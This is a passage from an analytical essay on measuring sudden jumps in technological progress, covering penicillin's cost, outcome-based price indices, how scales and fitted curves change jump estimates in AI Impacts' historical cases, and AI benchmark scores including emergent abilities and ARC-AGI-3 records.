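Penicillin's price fell 36-fold in three years, or about 70% a year. USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* describes the drug as nearly priceless in 1940, and gives a price of $20 a dose in July 1943 and $0.55 three years later. Manufacturers had learned to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of on the surface of flasks, and TIME's *Penicillin Production* says this helped cut the price by nearly 85%. At the wartime price in that article, $35 for a million units, the 1.2 million units that Mahoney gave each patient would have cost $42. At the bulk price TIME later reported, under 2 cents per 100,000 units, they would have cost under 24 cents.

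These figures cannot show a jump because there was no price before 1943 from which to draw a trend. Nor could just anyone buy penicillin at $20. According to TIME's *20th Century Seer*, the United States made only enough for about 50 patients in the winter of 1942. From June 1943, a committee divided the small supply among 22 groups of doctors, and the War Production Board, which ran American war industry, decided where all of it went.

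The price of a dose is also specific to one drug. A trend that covers mercury, arsenic and penicillin would need to use the cost of curing one patient with whatever treatment doctors had at the time.

### Pricing the outcome of a heart attack

Economists meet the same problem when they measure inflation while products keep changing. One solution is to price the outcome people want instead of the things they buy to get it. In *Are Medical Prices Declining?*, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1996) tried both approaches on heart attacks. They chose heart attacks because they are common, start at a definite moment, and have an important outcome, survival, that is easy to count. They used itemised bills from one teaching hospital from 1983 to 1994, and records from Medicare (American government insurance) of about 230,000 elderly patients a year from 1984 to 1991. The 1998 journal version has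 the same main result.

Their service price index follows the cost of a fixed list of services, such as a day in a hospital room or an hour in an operating theatre:

service price index = cost of the list at today's prices ÷ cost of the same list at the starting year's prices

Their cost of living index instead values what the treatment does for the patient:

cost of living index = 1 − (value of added life − added cost of treatment) ÷ cost of living in the starting year

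Here the cost of living in the starting year is about $110,000, the resources needed to support an elderly patient for the remaining five years or so of life. The two approaches gave opposite answers:

| Index | Yearly change after inflation |
|---|---|
| Official US index of medical prices | +3.4% |
| Fixed list of heart attack services at the hospital | +2.8% |
| The same kind of list, updated every year | +0.7% |
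| Payments for whole treatments, such as a bypass operation | +0.6% |
| Cost of living index for heart attack patients | −1.1% |

Updating the list made such a large difference because the price of a hospital room rose by 60% while the average stay fell by 36%. A fixed list still includes the days patients no longer spend in hospital, at the higher price.

The cost of living index fell because patients lived longer. Life expectancy after a heart attack rose from five years and two months in 1984 to five years and ten months in 1991, while hospital spending per patient in the year after the attack rose by $3,600. The economists valued a year of life at $25,000 beyond the basic cost of living and discounted later years by 3% a year. On those assumptions, the added life was worth about $11,000 more to the average patient than the additional treatment cost.

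A service price index is particularly poor at detecting jumps. When a new product appears, statisticians often link it into the index. This treats its quality-adjusted price as having changed by as much as other prices in its category. For example, balloon pumps that help a failing heart were absent from the hospital's bills in 1987 but made up almost 1% of the average heart attack bill by 1994. Linking them in adds their later price changes to the index but leaves out any benefit from their introduction. If statisticians had linked penicillin into an index of arsenic injections, the index would have missed the improvement that made penicillin important.

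### The price of light

Light is a simpler outcome to price, because a candle and an electric bulb produce the same thing in different amounts. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) estimated how efficiently people had turned fuel into light since Babylonian times, and used this to calculate the price of light itself rather than of candles, oil or electricity. Nordhaus found that traditional price indices overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, an error of 3.5% to 3.8% a year over 192 years. The gap between the official medical index and the heart attack cost of living index is similar, at about 4.5 percentage points a year.

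His 1996 chapter of the same name explains why the choice matters over long periods. Much of what people buy today did not exist in 1800, so no list of products can cover the whole period, but people were already buying light then.

Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his series in working time, from 100,000 BCE to 1992. A lumen is a unit of light output, and 1,000 lumen-hours is slightly more than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour. Counting hours of work avoids comparing money across centuries. A researcher could apply the discontinuity formula directly to such a series, but not to a list of lamp prices. The oldest values are so far apart, though, that no one could date a jump between two of them. The metric also ignores smoke, smell and the danger of fire, so it is narrower than inclusive cost.

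### Where outcome prices are weak

Health is harder to price than light, because somebody has to put a value on a year of life. Cutler and colleagues could not work out that value from what patients paid, because insurance covers most of the bill and patients may accept treatments that are worth less to them than they cost. They tried values from $10,000 to $50,000 for a year of life, which gave results ranging from no change in the index to a fall of 3.1% a year. A calculation from their figures shows that the index falls as long as a year of life is worth more than about $6,000, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. The size of the fall is much less certain, and the size of a jump would be equally uncertain.

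A small risk of death can add a lot to a treatment's inclusive cost. At the same $25,000 a year, the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life are worth $1 million before discounting, so the five-day drip's risk of death (between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300) costs $3,300 to $5,000 per patient in 1991 dollars. Mahoney's course of penicillin at the wartime price would have cost roughly $300 in the same dollars. If this is even approximately right, penicillin was much cheaper than the drip, although it took longer and the drug was expensive. The comparison is rough because people in the 1940s had lower incomes and would probably have paid less to avoid the same risk.

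It is also hard to know how much of an outcome is due to treatment. Heart attack patients might have lived longer because they smoked less or ate better. Cutler and colleagues therefore subtracted the gains of elderly people in general, whose life expectancy rose by four months while their hospital costs rose by about $400. This cut the net benefit from $11,000 to $5,000. Their index also leaves out quality of life. More survivors were admitted to hospital with heart failure in the year after the attack. The economists thought this might at worst cancel about a quarter of the improvement in survival.

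In *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments*, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (2001) use an approximation that values each additional gain in health, and each additional dollar spent, the same as the one before. This is reasonable for a few months of life, but they warn that the terms it leaves out could be important for major innovations. The method is therefore least accurate for the large changes that a metric for jumps needs to detect.

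Missing early data are a more basic obstacle. The heart attack index covers only eight years, too few to reveal much about jumps. A comparable index for syphilis would need dated figures for deaths caused by mercury and arsenic, hours spent on treatment, and the severity of side effects. AI Impacts could describe side effects only in words, as going from horrible and sometimes deadly to apparently bearable. It suggested that patients' willingness to be treated partly reflects these burdens, so the share who finished each treatment might serve as a substitute. But patients also left because they felt well, as the mercury patients of 1909 did, and nobody seems to have recorded completion rates for mercury.

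Sometimes the earlier price is undefined because no amount of money could buy the outcome. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infected abscess in 1836, and a cheap course of antibiotics would probably have saved him. Economists sometimes fill such gaps with a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. For a cure to a deadly disease, that might be everything the richest patient owns, so the size of the jump would depend on that patient's wealth.

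The cost of living index avoids this problem because it compares patients' health and spending before and after the change, without using the old price of a cure. For example, a new drug might cut the death rate of an infection among 40-year-olds from 80% to 20%. If survivors live another 40 years and each year is valued at $25,000, the drug is worth an average of about $600,000 per patient, minus its cost. The index can therefore measure the gain, but as with any first-of-a-kind invention, the gain can't be converted into years of previous progress if there was no earlier improvement.

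### Penicillin on four metrics

| Metric | Change with penicillin | Was there a jump? | How well the data support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure rate among patients who finished | From above 90% to between 60% and 85% | No | Fairly well, although doctors may have used different tests of cure |
| Deaths from syphilis | A faster but gradual decline | No | Well, with records from 1916, but most adult deaths come too long after infection to test the drug |
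| Inclusive cost | Much less danger and illness, and eventually much less time | Unclear; AI Impacts guesses not a large one | Poorly, with no series of past costs |
| Length of treatment | From about a year to eight days | Yes against the usual course, by roughly 140 years or more; no against the five-day arsenic drip | The lengths are well documented, but the earlier trend depends on two rough points |

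## How scales, cut-offs and fitted curves change the size of a jump

Researchers can agree on a metric, use the same records and still get very different sizes for the same jump. The size depends on the scale they use to measure progress, the curve they fit to the earlier records, any threshold an invention must pass before it can set a record, and small details of the metric's definition.

### One treatment on four scales

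Suppose 50% of patients with an infection survived in 1900 and 70% in 1920, and a new treatment raised survival to 95% in 1921. The discontinuity formula divides the latest gain by the past yearly gain, then subtracts the one year that passed. A researcher could measure those gains in percentage points, the logarithm of the survival rate, the logarithm of the death rate, or log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of survivors to deaths.

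| Scale | 1900 | 1920 | 1921 | Yearly change, 1900–1920 | Change, 1920–1921 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, in percentage points | 50 | 70 | 95 | 1 | 25 | 24.0 |
| Logarithm of survival | 3.91 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 0.0168 | 0.305 | 17.2 |
| Log-odds of survival | 0 | 0.85 | 2.94 | 0.0424 | 2.097 | 48.5 |
| Logarithm of the death rate | 3.91 | 3.40 | 1.61 | −0.0255 | −1.792 | 69.2 |

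Each scale assumes something different about what would have happened without the new treatment:

- In percentage points, every extra survivor per hundred patients is the same amount of progress. The old trend would have reached 100% in 1950 and then passed it, which is impossible.
- On the logarithm of survival, the share of survivors grows by about 1.7% of itself each year. This suits a treatment that rarely works, where going from 1% to 2% is a doubling. Here it would have reached 100% in 1941.
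- On the logarithm of the death rate, doctors prevent about 2.5% of the remaining deaths each year. The rate never reaches zero, and the new treatment is a sixfold cut in deaths.
- On log-odds, the ratio of survivors to deaths grows by about 4.3% a year. The trend can never go below 0% or above 100%, and the result is the same whether the researcher counts survivors or deaths.

The log-odds equal the logarithm of survival minus the logarithm of the death rate, so the log-odds result lies between the other two logarithmic results if both rates were improving. Log-odds behave much like the logarithm of survival when few patients survive, and much like the logarithm of the death rate when few die.

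All four results are between 10 and 100 years, so AI Impacts would call the jump moderate on any of the four scales. A smaller improvement could fall on either side of the ten-year cut-off, depending on the scale. If survival had reached only 80% in 1921, the jump would have been 9 years in percentage points, 7 on the logarithm of survival, 12 on log-odds and 15 on the logarithm of the death rate.

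AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential curve, but in this case that doesn't settle which curve to use. An exponential fitted to survival gives a jump of 17 years, while one fitted to deaths gives a jump of 69 years.

The researcher should plot all the earlier records on each scale and choose the one where they come closest to a straight line. Two records are not enough, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. An extra figure from 1880 would help. If survival was 36% that year, the earlier records would form a straight line on the logarithm of survival, and if it was 17%, they would do so on the logarithm of the death rate. A figure of 30% would fit percentage points and log-odds equally well, so the researcher should then report both 24 and 48.5 years.

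### Time and speed

Sempere found a large effect of scale in real records. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he measured how quickly people had travelled around the world, first in units of time and then in the logarithm of time:

| Year | What changed | Years early, by time | Years early, by logarithm of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later sailors followed the first two expeditions | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replaced big expeditions | 740 | 1,986 |
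| 1931 | Aircraft replaced ships | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth | 1 | 27.5 |

Measured by time, Gagarin's flight was almost exactly on the existing trend, in which the record fell by 6.1 hours a year. But the flight took 108 minutes, so at that pace the record would have reached zero less than four months later. Sempere noted that a straight line would eventually predict negative travel times, and thought an exponential or hyperbolic curve was a more natural fit.

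With logarithms, it also doesn't matter whether you measure time or speed. Halving the time of a journey doubles its average speed, and the two changes are the same size on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, time and speed can give very different answers. For example, the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic at 18.6 knots in 1884 and about 26 knots in 1909, and Alcock and Brown's plane averaged 106 knots in 1919. A straight line through those two liner records alone puts the flight 260 years early if it is fitted to speed, 37 years early if fitted to crossing time, and 95 years early if fitted to the logarithm of either.

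AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* uses speed because it roughly corrects for routes of different lengths. From a longer series of records, it calculated that the flight was 351 years early. Speed is a reasonable metric, but a researcher who uses it on an ordinary scale should repeat the calculation with crossing time. If the two results differ greatly, a logarithmic scale is usually safer.

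### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The largest disagreement over a curve concerns the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. By that trend, the ship was 416 years early in tonnage, an old estimate of cargo capacity based on length and width, and 407 years early in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside.

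The navy's ships had actually been growing faster than an exponential. The researchers found that a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a particular date, fitted the data well:

tonnage = 1 ÷ (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants fitted to the data. If the formula is right, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line, and tonnage becomes infinite when that line reaches zero. The fitted line reaches zero in about 1869.

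Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early in tonnage and 13 in displacement. But the tonnage curve becomes infinite in 1869, 11 years after the ship's launch in 1858, so even a ship a thousand times larger would have been only 11 years early. The small figure mostly reflects how close the launch was to that date, so it is a poor measure of how unusual the ship was.

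There is some evidence for the hyperbola, though. A good way to compare two curves is to fit both to the older records and see which better predicts the later ones. Using only the navy's records for 1701 (1,883 tons) and 1804 (2,530 tons), the two curves predict:

| Year | Actual record | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | 3,759 tons | 2,903 tons | 3,640 tons |
| 1859 | 4,116 tons | 2,962 tons | 4,078 tons |

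The hyperbola does much better. It also removes every jump of more than ten years from the navy's own records, while the exponential leaves eleven in tonnage and six in displacement. The test is not completely fair, because the researchers chose the shape of the curve, including the cube root, after seeing the later records.

Neither curve worked well after 1858. One implied that ships would become infinitely large around 1869, and the other that it would take four centuries for a ship to match the *Great Eastern*. Other ships surpassed it in length in 1899, in gross tonnage in 1901, and in passenger capacity in 1913.

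Sempere measured the jump by this wait and got about 41 years, based on length. Using length instead of tonnage probably explains little of the gap between 41 and 416 years. If ships kept the same proportions, volume would grow as the cube of length. Switching from length to volume would then triple both the past growth rate and the new gain on a logarithmic scale, so the result in years would stay the same.

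The time others take to catch up with an old invention is a useful check on the size of the jump, because it does not require fitting a curve. It does not help with recent inventions, and it can mislead if the invention changed what people did next. For example, the *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, which may have discouraged other shipowners from building anything so large.

### Shah's complaint about curves chosen afterwards

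Rohin Shah objected to another AI Impacts curve, this time for telecommunications. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tracks a link's data rate multiplied by the distance it can carry the data. Optical fibre was 27 years ahead of an exponential trend in this quantity. The researchers preferred a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. This curve fitted the records from 1840 to 2015 better and showed no jumps of more than ten years. They concluded that progress had probably been continuous.

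Shah thought radio's history of fast progress and frequent innovations was compatible with smooth progress. But he sympathised with the criticism that the researchers had found a line that made the data look smooth, and said he would not have picked a double exponential before seeing the data.

AI Impacts also applied its preference for simple curves unevenly in these two cases. It used an exponential for the *Great Eastern*, which therefore counts as a large jump. Optical fibre would have been a moderate jump on an exponential, but the group used a more complicated curve, on which it was not a jump at all. Each choice may be defensible, but the difference matters when comparing the two cases.

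AI Impacts has a better argument about optical fibre that does not depend on the curve. The data cover only the main types of system, not minor improvements. The best coaxial cables (the copper cables that came before fibre) were better than the data suggest, and the first fibres were worse. AI Impacts thought the real difference was probably no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress at the rate of the time. In 2023 it added a warning that the page contains uncorrected errors, but thought the overall conclusion was probably unaffected.

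To guard against Shah's problem, researchers can write down which curves they will use before looking at the event, and fit them only to data from before it. If a more complicated curve still seems necessary, they should also report the result from the simple one.

### Where the earlier trend begins

Even with a straight line, the size of a jump depends on how much history the line covers. AI Impacts (2019) found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it compared them with a single line through the whole series. When it split the same records into several lines, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The record rose by only 1.8 mph a year shortly before the first jet-propelled car, and then by 164 mph a year. The later gains amount to many more years of progress when they are measured against a line that covers only the slow years.

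The same problem arises with book prices in England, for which the data are worse. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* reports two large drops, one around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment, and one after the printing press. If the trend is measured from after the first drop, the press caused a jump for a wide range of plausible past rates of change. If it is measured from earlier, printing may have just continued a long decline in prices. The data before 1450 consist of only 32 price quotes, too few to tell which view is right.

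The remedy is to calculate the jump from every starting date that has a good historical justification, and report the range. If a jump appears from only one starting date, the reason for choosing that date should be strong enough to convince someone who does not know the result. The same applies to estimates of how fast AI systems are improving, because the estimated doubling time changes with the years included.

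### When a threshold delays progress

The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, shows how a researcher can check whether a jump came from an entry condition by looking at the same measure without that condition. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956, so nothing unusual happened to plane speeds in 1919. A French racing plane had already reached 130 mph before the First World War, faster than Alcock and Brown flew.

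The change was in how far planes could fly. The Wright brothers flew about 24 miles in October 1905, and the German pilot Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles nonstop in February 1914. The record distance grew by an average of about 57% a year between those flights. At that pace, it would have reached 1,600 miles, roughly the distance needed to cross the Atlantic, in early 1915. Ingold averaged about 65 mph, already more than twice the speed of the fastest liner.

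Someone watching both quantities in 1914 could therefore have predicted a large jump in the Atlantic speed record within a few years, and could have estimated its size fairly well. The predicted date would have been too early, partly because the war intervened and a newspaper suspended its prize for the first crossing. Flying over the ocean was also harder than flying over land, because a pilot had nowhere to land if the engine failed.

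AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* includes the same 351-year jump because Alcock and Brown's plane could have carried a weapon. It also includes the jump of about 500 years from the first intercontinental missile.

The missile's jump was even easier to foresee, because for a ballistic missile, range and speed are closely connected. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired at the most efficient angle travels:

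range = 2 × (horizontal speed)² ÷ g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest, about 2,600 kilometres, requires a horizontal speed of about 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots. AI Impacts was unsure how fast the first missile flew but thought 10,000 knots was likely. To be less than a hundred years ahead of the trend, the missile would have had to fly slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed less than 300 kilometres away.

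A forecaster could therefore have used the trend in rocket range to estimate when a missile would cross the ocean, and the formula to estimate its speed. Grace points out that a jump was not guaranteed, because if planes had been improving as fast as rockets, a plane might have been almost as fast as the first missile able to make the crossing.

Whenever a metric has an entry condition, a researcher should also plot progress towards meeting that condition, such as range, and the performance of inventions that don't yet meet it, such as the speed of short-range planes. If both rise smoothly, the jump is real for anyone who wants to cross the ocean, but it is poor evidence that the underlying technology improved suddenly. AI tests that give credit only for completely correct answers can produce jumps in the same way.

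### The length of a telegram

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* bases the first telegraph cable's 2,085-year jump on a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily. The length matters because a ship takes the same time to carry a long letter as a short one, while a telegraph operator takes longer to send a longer message.

The 1858 cable was extremely slow. Queen Victoria's message of 98 words took about 16 hours, or roughly 6 words an hour. Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, which implies a voyage of about nine and a half days. But the cable's speed varied. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), President James Buchanan's reply of 149 words took 10 hours, or about 15 words an hour. At that rate, the cable would have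 beaten a ship for messages of up to about 3,400 words:

| Length of message | Time at the speed of the Queen's message | Time at the speed of Buchanan's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words (about 140 characters) | 4 hours | Under 2 hours |
| 98 words | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| 1,400 words | 9.5 days | 4 days |
| 3,400 words | 23 days | 9.5 days |

The jump is therefore huge for a short message, smaller for a long one, and nonexistent for a newspaper. A researcher should repeat the calculation for several lengths and report the length at which the advantage disappears. It would be better still to find out the length of the messages people wanted to send.

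AI Impacts expected that restricting the metric to the Atlantic would make a jump more likely, because the restriction excludes inventions that carried messages only over land, such as the semaphore telegraph, a chain of signalling towers. People had been sending messages faster than a horse or a ship for some time before 1858, but not across an ocean.

What counts as sending a message also matters. Sempere notes that official diplomatic messages between the United States and the Soviet Union typically took six hours to deliver during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A metric based on the time a signal spends in a cable would miss most of these delays.

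The cable also raises the question of whether a record should still count after the technology that set it fails. The cable stopped working after a few weeks, and people had to go back to sending messages by ship for the next eight years. The best speed ever achieved rose in 1858 and stayed there, but the best speed available to senders rose, fell, and rose again in 1866.

AI Impacts calculated that the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years early on the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years early on the height of the tallest structure standing at the time. The all-time record had barely moved since the pyramids, while the standing record had risen and fallen much more as cathedral spires were built and later fell. Three cathedrals were large jumps in the standing record even though they never held the all-time record. The all-time record is probably better for measuring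 what people had learned to build, but a measure of what people could use should fall when an old invention stops working.

### How often someone took a measurement

A metric measured once a century cannot show whether a change took one year or ninety. AI Impacts has estimates of how many books Western Europe produced in the previous hundred years, with one estimate per century until 1500 and one every fifty years after that. By these estimates, output was 180 years ahead of the trend in 1500 and 138 years ahead in 1550. The researchers warned that these results are little evidence of whether yearly production jumped.

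A gradual change can easily produce figures of this size. Before the printing press, the rate of book production doubled about every 104 years, and afterwards it doubled about every 43 years. Suppose that yearly output switched from the slow rate to the fast one immediately after a measurement, with no sudden rise. The next measurement would be early by:

years early = years between measurements × (old doubling time ÷ new doubling time − 1)

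With measurements a century apart, this gives 100 × (104 ÷ 43 − 1), or about 142 years. With yearly measurements, each new figure would be 1.4 years early, far below the ten-year cut-off. A smooth change in the growth rate could therefore account for most of the 180 years.

Infrequent measurements can also hide a jump. If book production had risen by fifty years' worth of progress in 1410 and then stayed level until 1460, a measurement in 1500 would have been exactly on trend. The formula above gives a rough test of whether the data are detailed enough. If a plausible change in the growth rate would produce a figure as large as the measured jump, the researcher should say only that the change happened between the two measurements, not that it was abrupt. More frequent records from around the event might settle the question. For printed books, a count of dated titles in library catalogues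 might work, though it would not supply the yearly trend before printing.

Missing records cause similar errors. Columbus's second voyage to the Americas counts as 1,465 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, mainly because it was much faster than his first. AI Impacts doubts that better technology was the reason. Crossing times vary, his crew had gained experience, and this time they knew where they were going. If there had been a longer history of crossings, his first voyage would not have been a record.

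The researchers handled a gap in the records before Concorde, the supersonic airliner, more carefully. Concorde was 19 years early when it set the Atlantic passenger record in 1973, but they had found no records for the previous fifteen years, and steady, unrecorded progress during that gap could have made Concorde look like a jump. A 1965 model of airliner had set the subsonic record in 1979, so they repeated the calculation as if a plane of that type had flown just as fast in 1965. Concorde was still about twenty years early. Adding a plausible missing record in this way takes a few minutes and is worth doing whenever there is a long gap just before a jump.

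## Test scores as metrics of AI capability

Researchers usually measure an AI system by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that every system attempts. Like a cure rate, the score is a share of successes, so it must lie between 0% and 100%. Each problem normally counts as solved or unsolved, with no credit for a near miss, just as each patient counts as cured or not cured. Once the best systems solve almost every problem, the benchmark is saturated, and the score stops rising even if the systems keep improving. A new drug likewise has little room to raise the cure rate when the older treatment already cures 90% of patients.

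Benchmarks reach that limit much sooner than cure rates do. AI Impacts had a century of figures for syphilis deaths, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in a little over five months. With so little history, a small change in how people score or run a test can create or remove a jump.

### Abilities that appear with size

The best-known claim about jumps in AI scores is about jumps as models get larger, not jumps over time. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers can scale it up by giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack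 it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it.

One example of a jump in test scores comes from arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later beat chance with a 540-billion-parameter model of much the same design.

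Whether a jump with model size is also a jump over time depends on how fast developers scale up. Suppose an ability appears gradually as training computation grows a hundredfold. If developers increase computation tenfold each year, the ability takes two years to appear. If one company makes the whole increase in a single release, the ability appears with that release.

### All-or-nothing scoring

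Wei and colleagues warned that scoring could hide gradual gains, because many tests give no credit for partly right answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this was the main explanation for emergent abilities.

Their argument starts from how a model writes an answer. It produces one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose the model has a chance p of getting each token right, and the answer has L tokens. If the tokens are independent of each other, then:

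chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five digits, the two measures give very different pictures of the same progress:

| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, the chance of a correct digit rises by the same amount and the number of wrong digits falls by the same amount. But the share of fully correct answers rises by 5 percentage points in the first step and by 26 in the last. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not independent, but they found that the simple model reproduced the shape of the published jumps.

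They tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same answers in two ways. When only a fully correct answer counted, the models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly. When the score was the number of token changes, additions or removals needed to correct the answer, the models improved smoothly with size.

Next, they gave the models many more questions. Every model then scored above chance even under all-or-nothing scoring, including those that had seemed unable to do arithmetic. This matters for first-of-a-kind capabilities because a recorded zero may only mean the test was too short. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions.

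For models they could not run, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives a point only for an exact match with the expected answer, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench scores use those two metrics. More convincingly, the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the right answer. By choosing a sharper metric, they also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any.

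### Evidence that some jumps remain

Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that a lack of partial credit could not explain every jump in scores. Models also improved abruptly on tasks where they only chose between options, with no long answer to get partly right.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) objects to the Brier score because it can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct equally often. One model always gives the first option a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, while another always gives each option 25%. Neither knows anything about the questions, and both would be right a quarter of the time. But the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 1.02 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. The score can therefore improve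 smoothly as a model's guesses become better calibrated, before the model has learned anything about the questions.

Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text in training. They found that some abilities appeared only when loss fell below a certain level, even when they used continuous metrics.

Later work has mostly supported a mixed answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, while small models trained. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same time, which a pass mark could not have caused. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous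 metrics and inside the models during single training runs, but it is still unclear which changes in behaviour come from a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

Researchers also disagree about whether these are new abilities at all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models are simply better at learning from examples in the prompt and following instructions, and that these gains are predictable.

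A sharp change during training is weak evidence of a jump in progress over calendar time. Training takes weeks or months, and the public sees only the finished model, so a change that looks sudden to an engineer watching the training could be part of a smooth trend across yearly releases.

The choice between smooth and all-or-nothing scores depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who needs a correct total has no use for a sum with one wrong digit, just as a traveller in 1914 had no use for a plane that could fly halfway across the Atlantic. The all-or-nothing score measures usefulness, while the smooth score measures a precursor, which is most valuable if it shows in advance when the useful score will rise. Per-digit accuracy does this for five-digit answers, because a model will get half of them right when its chance of getting each digit right reaches 87%. Smooth scores don't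 always allow such predictions. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved smoothly on six BIG-Bench tasks while accuracy stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise.

### Working out a jump on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Its ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The foundation keeps most of the games private to stop developers from preparing for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the scoring. For each completed level:

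level score = (number of actions by a good human player ÷ number of actions by the AI)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. But the testers stop a model that uses more than five times the human number, so a model scores at least about 4% on any level it completes and 0% on any it doesn't.

The levels also come in a fixed order, and later ones count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third, so a model that cannot solve the third level gets at most 20%. If a model has the same chance of solving each level it reaches and plays as efficiently as the human, its average score rises from 3% to 12%, 37% and 69% as that chance rises from 25% to 50%, 75% and 90%. Like all-or-nothing scoring of long answers, this makes a sharp rise in scores more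 likely even if the underlying skill improves steadily.

ARC Prize advertises a human score of 100% because at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games under the benchmark's scoring formula.

The record had moved four times by early September 2026. The last two columns of the table show how early or late the September score was if the trend starts at each date and ends on 24 July:

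| Date | Model | Score | September result, in percentage points | September result, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 92 days early | 4 days late |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 19 days early | 19 days late |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 19 days late | 29 days late |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | End of trend | End of trend |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Score to judge | Score to judge |

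Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the GPT models. In the first row, the score rose by 29.66 points in 121 days, about 0.245 points a day. At that rate, the next gain of 32.54 points would have taken 133 days. It took 41, so it came about three months early. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of successes divided by failures), the score rose from −5.29 in March to −0.84 in July, or 0.0368 a day. At that rate, the rise to 0.52 in September would have taken 37 days, so the actual 41 days was almost exactly on trend.

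The odds of success grew 86-fold between March and July and fourfold between July and September, but the score rose by about the same number of points in both periods. The two scales differ because the score started so close to zero.

Both results in the first row depend on only two earlier scores, too few to show which scale is better, and a later starting date can make the same September score look late. The comparison is also uncertain because, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize had little time to test the model and ran it only at "high", a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at "max" and 54.8% at "high". The lower score would be two months early in points and about two weeks late in log-odds. The two companies' settings may not be equivalent, but comparing one company's strongest setting with another's second strongest makes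 a jump look larger.

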